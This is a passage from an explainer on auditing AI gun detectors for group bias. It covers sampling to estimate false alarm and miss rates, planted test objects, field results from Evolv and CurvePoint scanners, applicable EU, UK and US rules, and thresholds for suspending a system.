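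Suppose a group of White officers and a group of Black officers each shoot six White people and four Black people. The White officers met 6,000 White people and 1,000 Black people, so they shot 1 in 1,000 White people and 4 in 1,000 Black people. The Black officers met 6,000 White people and 4,000 Black people, so they shot 1 in 1,000 of both. A list of the people shot would have the same racial makeup for both groups of officers.

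The researchers at first corrected the paper but stood by its findings. Critics called the correction an "opaque half measure", according to Retraction Watch's *A study finding no evidence of racial bias in police shootings earns a correction* (2020). Two months later, Cesario and Johnson explained in *Statement on the retraction of "Officer characteristics and racial disparities"* (2020) why they had asked the journal to withdraw the paper. They wrote that they had been "careless when describing the inferences that could be made", and that others had cited the paper as proof that Black and White Americans were equally likely to be shot, a question it did not address. They denied that public pressure or the politics of people who cited the paper had influenced them, according to Retraction Watch's *Retraction of paper on police killings and race not due to "mob pressure"* (2020).

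An alert log can lead to the same mistake. Suppose a vendor announces that half of the people its detector wrongly flagged were White. That figure leaves out everyone who walked past without setting off an alarm, so it doesn't show how often the detector wrongly flags people of each race.

### Finding the people who set off no alarm

Knox and colleagues recommend collecting data on everyone police see, or on a random sample. They suggest starting with traffic stops, because highway cameras already photograph passing cars and researchers could match the license plates to police records. Such data is easier to collect for a camera-based gun detector, because its cameras also film the people it doesn't flag. But security systems often delete footage within weeks, so the operator has to start saving a sample before the audit begins.

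The auditor first uses the sample to estimate how many of the passages past the cameras are by members of each group. In the school with 80,000 passages, the auditor could have people label 4,000 chosen at random. If 1,000 of those passages show members of group B, that group's share of all passages is between about 24% and 26%, or roughly 19,000 to 21,000. Enrollment figures are a poor substitute, because some students walk past cameras far more often than others.

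As with matched pairs, at least two people should label each clip without knowing whether it set off an alert. Errors in the group labels tend to make a real gap look smaller. If two groups of equal size have actual false alarm rates of 1% and 3%, and the labelers put 10% of each group into the other, the measured rates will be 1.2% and 2.8%. Labelers should also judge the object themselves rather than rely on an entry saying that police found nothing, because the person may have put the object down or handed it to a friend before police arrived.

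Random footage is far less useful for finding misses. If ten people in a million carry guns, 10,000 random clips will probably contain none. The auditor can improve the odds by choosing more clips that scored just below the alert threshold. Suppose a million passages produce 1,000 alerts and another 10,000 passages score in this band. Reviewers check 2,000 clips from the band and find two guns, which suggests about ten in the whole band. They also check 2,000 of the remaining 989,000 clips and find none, but by the rule of three, those 989,000 could still contain up to about 1,500 guns.

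Economists have used a related idea to correct police records. Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025), in *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, use the fact that some officers arrest people more readily than others. The additional people arrested by the officers who arrest more readily give some indication of whom their colleagues let go. They estimate that in Chicago and Seattle, Black people made up 56% of those arrested but about 49% of those at risk of arrest. Similarly, lowering a detector's threshold for a sample of clips gives information about the people it normally ignores, though not about guns to which it gives very low scores.

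Planted test objects can reveal missed guns. Volunteers carry disabled guns and harmless objects past the cameras at ordinary times, and the auditor counts how many guns the detector misses. In similar tests of airport security, undercover American investigators carried fake weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 tries, ABC News reported in 2015. A list of confiscated items would not have shown these failures.

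Volunteers from each group should carry the same objects along the same routes. The test has to be fairly large. If the detector missed 5% of guns in 200 passes by group A and 10% in 200 passes by group B, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would still run from about 0 to 10 percentage points. The precautions for drills apply here too, especially warning the police and keeping armed officers away.

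Finally, the auditor should give each alert a number that stays with it from the camera to the reviewer, the dispatcher and the officer. *Toward a General Causal Framework for the Study of Racial Bias in Policing* criticizes researchers for studying traffic stops, arrests and force separately, which gives an incomplete picture of the process. A school has the same problem if its alerts, phone calls and police reports are in three databases that nobody can link.

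During the audit, strangers watch footage of people who did nothing wrong, many of them children. The operator can limit the intrusion by having the labelers work on its premises and by keeping the counts but deleting the clips. Some parents may still object, so the school should ask them before the audit starts.

### Weapon detectors in the field

In the summer of 2024, New York police tested Evolv's weapons scanners at 20 subway stations over 30 days and, unusually, published the number of scans. By the police department's count, 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. The false alarm rate was about 4.3%, and roughly one alarm in eleven was correct. If police scanned three million riders a day with the same false alarm rate, they would get nearly 130,000 false alarms a day.

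The trial provides little evidence about whether the scanners can find guns, because nobody knows whether any of the riders had one that the machines missed. Riders could also refuse a scan and leave, so anyone with a gun could easily avoid one. The published figures were not broken down by race or sex.

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American law against deceptive advertising, accused Evolv of overstating how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless belongings. In one incident in the complaint, a student brought a seven-inch knife into a school and stabbed another student. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Tech & Society*, Proctor High School in Utica, New York, stopped using its Evolv scanner after the scanner missed a knife. The settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv said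 the case concerned its past marketing and not the effectiveness of its technology. The commission's case did not address differences between groups.

A more recent failure involved Wi-AI, a weapon detector made by CurvePoint that has no cameras. Its sensors measure how people and the things they carry change the Wi-Fi signals around them. *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) reported that Hempfield Area, a Pennsylvania school district, would join about 15 across the country in trying it. By November 2026, Hempfield Area High School had switched it off, according to *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (TechSpot, 2026). The detector had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs.

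The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, and its superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said the system was "not near" that. CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, replied that the school was a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges". Even 95% accuracy might not have been good enough. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of 2,000 students each morning, staff would face 100 false alarms a day.

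TechSpot gives no counts of false alarms, misses or people scanned. CurvePoint says its system can work without storing information that identifies individuals. This protects students' privacy, but it leaves an auditor no picture to check what somebody was carrying or which group they belonged to. The auditor would need observers at the door or volunteers carrying known objects. Skin tone probably doesn't affect a Wi-Fi signal, but a wheelchair, a metal implant or a person's size might.

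As of December 2026, no published field result for a weapon detector appears to compare false alarm or miss rates between groups, so whether these systems treat everybody alike in use remains untested.

### Which rules require testing

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements, but they haven't taken effect yet and may not cover gun detectors. Developers of a system that the Act classes as high-risk must examine their data for possible bias, state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, report how it performs for particular groups. Organizations that use such a system must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights. The Act doesn't limit how much a system's performance may differ between groups.

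These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. For systems already on the market, the duties start later or apply only once their design changes significantly.

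The list includes software that ranks emergency calls, like the language models in the audit by Guey and colleagues, and software that identifies people by their faces from a distance. The list doesn't mention cameras that only detect guns, so a school in the EU could probably buy one without triggering these duties. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

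Under the Equality Act, British public bodies must take reasonable steps to find out whether the systems they use are biased by race or sex. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully, partly because the force had not done this for its live facial recognition. The same duty applies to state schools, so a school with a gun detector would be unwise to rely on the vendor's word that it is unbiased.

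In the United States, the main federal rules cover only federal agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, gave agencies one year to introduce minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, and stop using it if it doesn't meet the requirements, although officials can grant waivers. Under the memorandum, agencies should consider civil rights but don't have to compare error rates by group. The memorandum also exempts national security systems and doesn't bind school districts or local police, who use most of the detectors discussed here.

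The Pentagon has a separate policy for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which doesn't apply to police pistols. The January 2023 version requires realistic testing and designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also refers to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for steps to minimize unintended bias. However, it sets no limit on how often a weapon may mistake civilians for fighters, and it doesn't require separate results for different ethnic groups.

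An American school district can therefore run a gun detector for years without federal AI rules requiring it to count errors by group. Lawsuits may put more pressure on vendors. Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable*, reports on the Kenwood case, which could decide whether a vendor has to pay when an alert goes wrong. Until the case is decided, a district can make counting errors by group a term of its contract, along with a right to the logs, permission to plant test objects and a refund if the system fails.

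### When to suspend a system

Before switching the system on, the operator should decide what would make it suspend use, because after an incident the people who bought the detector have an interest in explaining the problem away. The limits in this table are examples for a school.

| What happens | What the school does |
|---|---|
| Police search someone or draw weapons after a reviewer has cancelled the alert | Stops sending alerts beyond the reviewers until a drill shows that cancellations reach everyone |
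| The detector misses 10 or more of 100 planted guns, when the agreed limit is 5% | Stops relying on it and brings back other checks |
| The whole 95% interval for the gap in false alarm rates is above the agreed limit | Runs the detector silently while the developer looks for the cause |
| The vendor changes the model or the threshold without a new test | Returns to the tested version |
| Logs or footage samples are missing, so nobody can calculate error rates | Stops alerts until counting resumes |

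In silent mode the detector records scores but alerts nobody, so the auditor can keep collecting data without putting students at risk. After a wrongful search at gunpoint, the school should not wait for statistics, because one such search is enough to show that the chain from alert to search can fail.

The statistical triggers will sometimes go off by chance. A detector that misses exactly 5% of guns would miss 10 or more out of 100 about 3% of the time, which is a tolerable risk. At the school with false alarm rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, the interval for the gap between groups runs from 0.12 to 0.28 percentage points if each passage counts as independent, so an agreed limit of 0.1 points would trigger a suspension. Repeated passages by the same students would widen the interval, and the auditor might need more data before deciding.

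The more often an auditor tests a system, the stricter the significance threshold for each test needs to be. If an auditor tests for a difference every month at the 5% level, a detector that treats both groups alike has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year, assuming each month's data are independent. Testing at about 0.4% each month lowers this chance to 5%, but makes a real gap harder to detect quickly.

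Suspending a veto can do more harm than leaving it on. In the earlier example of the police pistol, the camera protected group B less well, but disabling it would have left both groups worse off. In such a case, the gap between groups is a reason to repair the camera quickly while it stays in use. A high rate of wrongful blocks, however, would justify switching the lock off, because an officer whose gun won't fire at an attacker is in immediate danger.

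Somebody who didn't choose the system and doesn't depend on the vendor should have the power to suspend it. The same person should decide when to turn it back on, after the repaired version has passed a test with new cases. If the developer tuned the repair on the cases that exposed the fault, passing those again proves very little.
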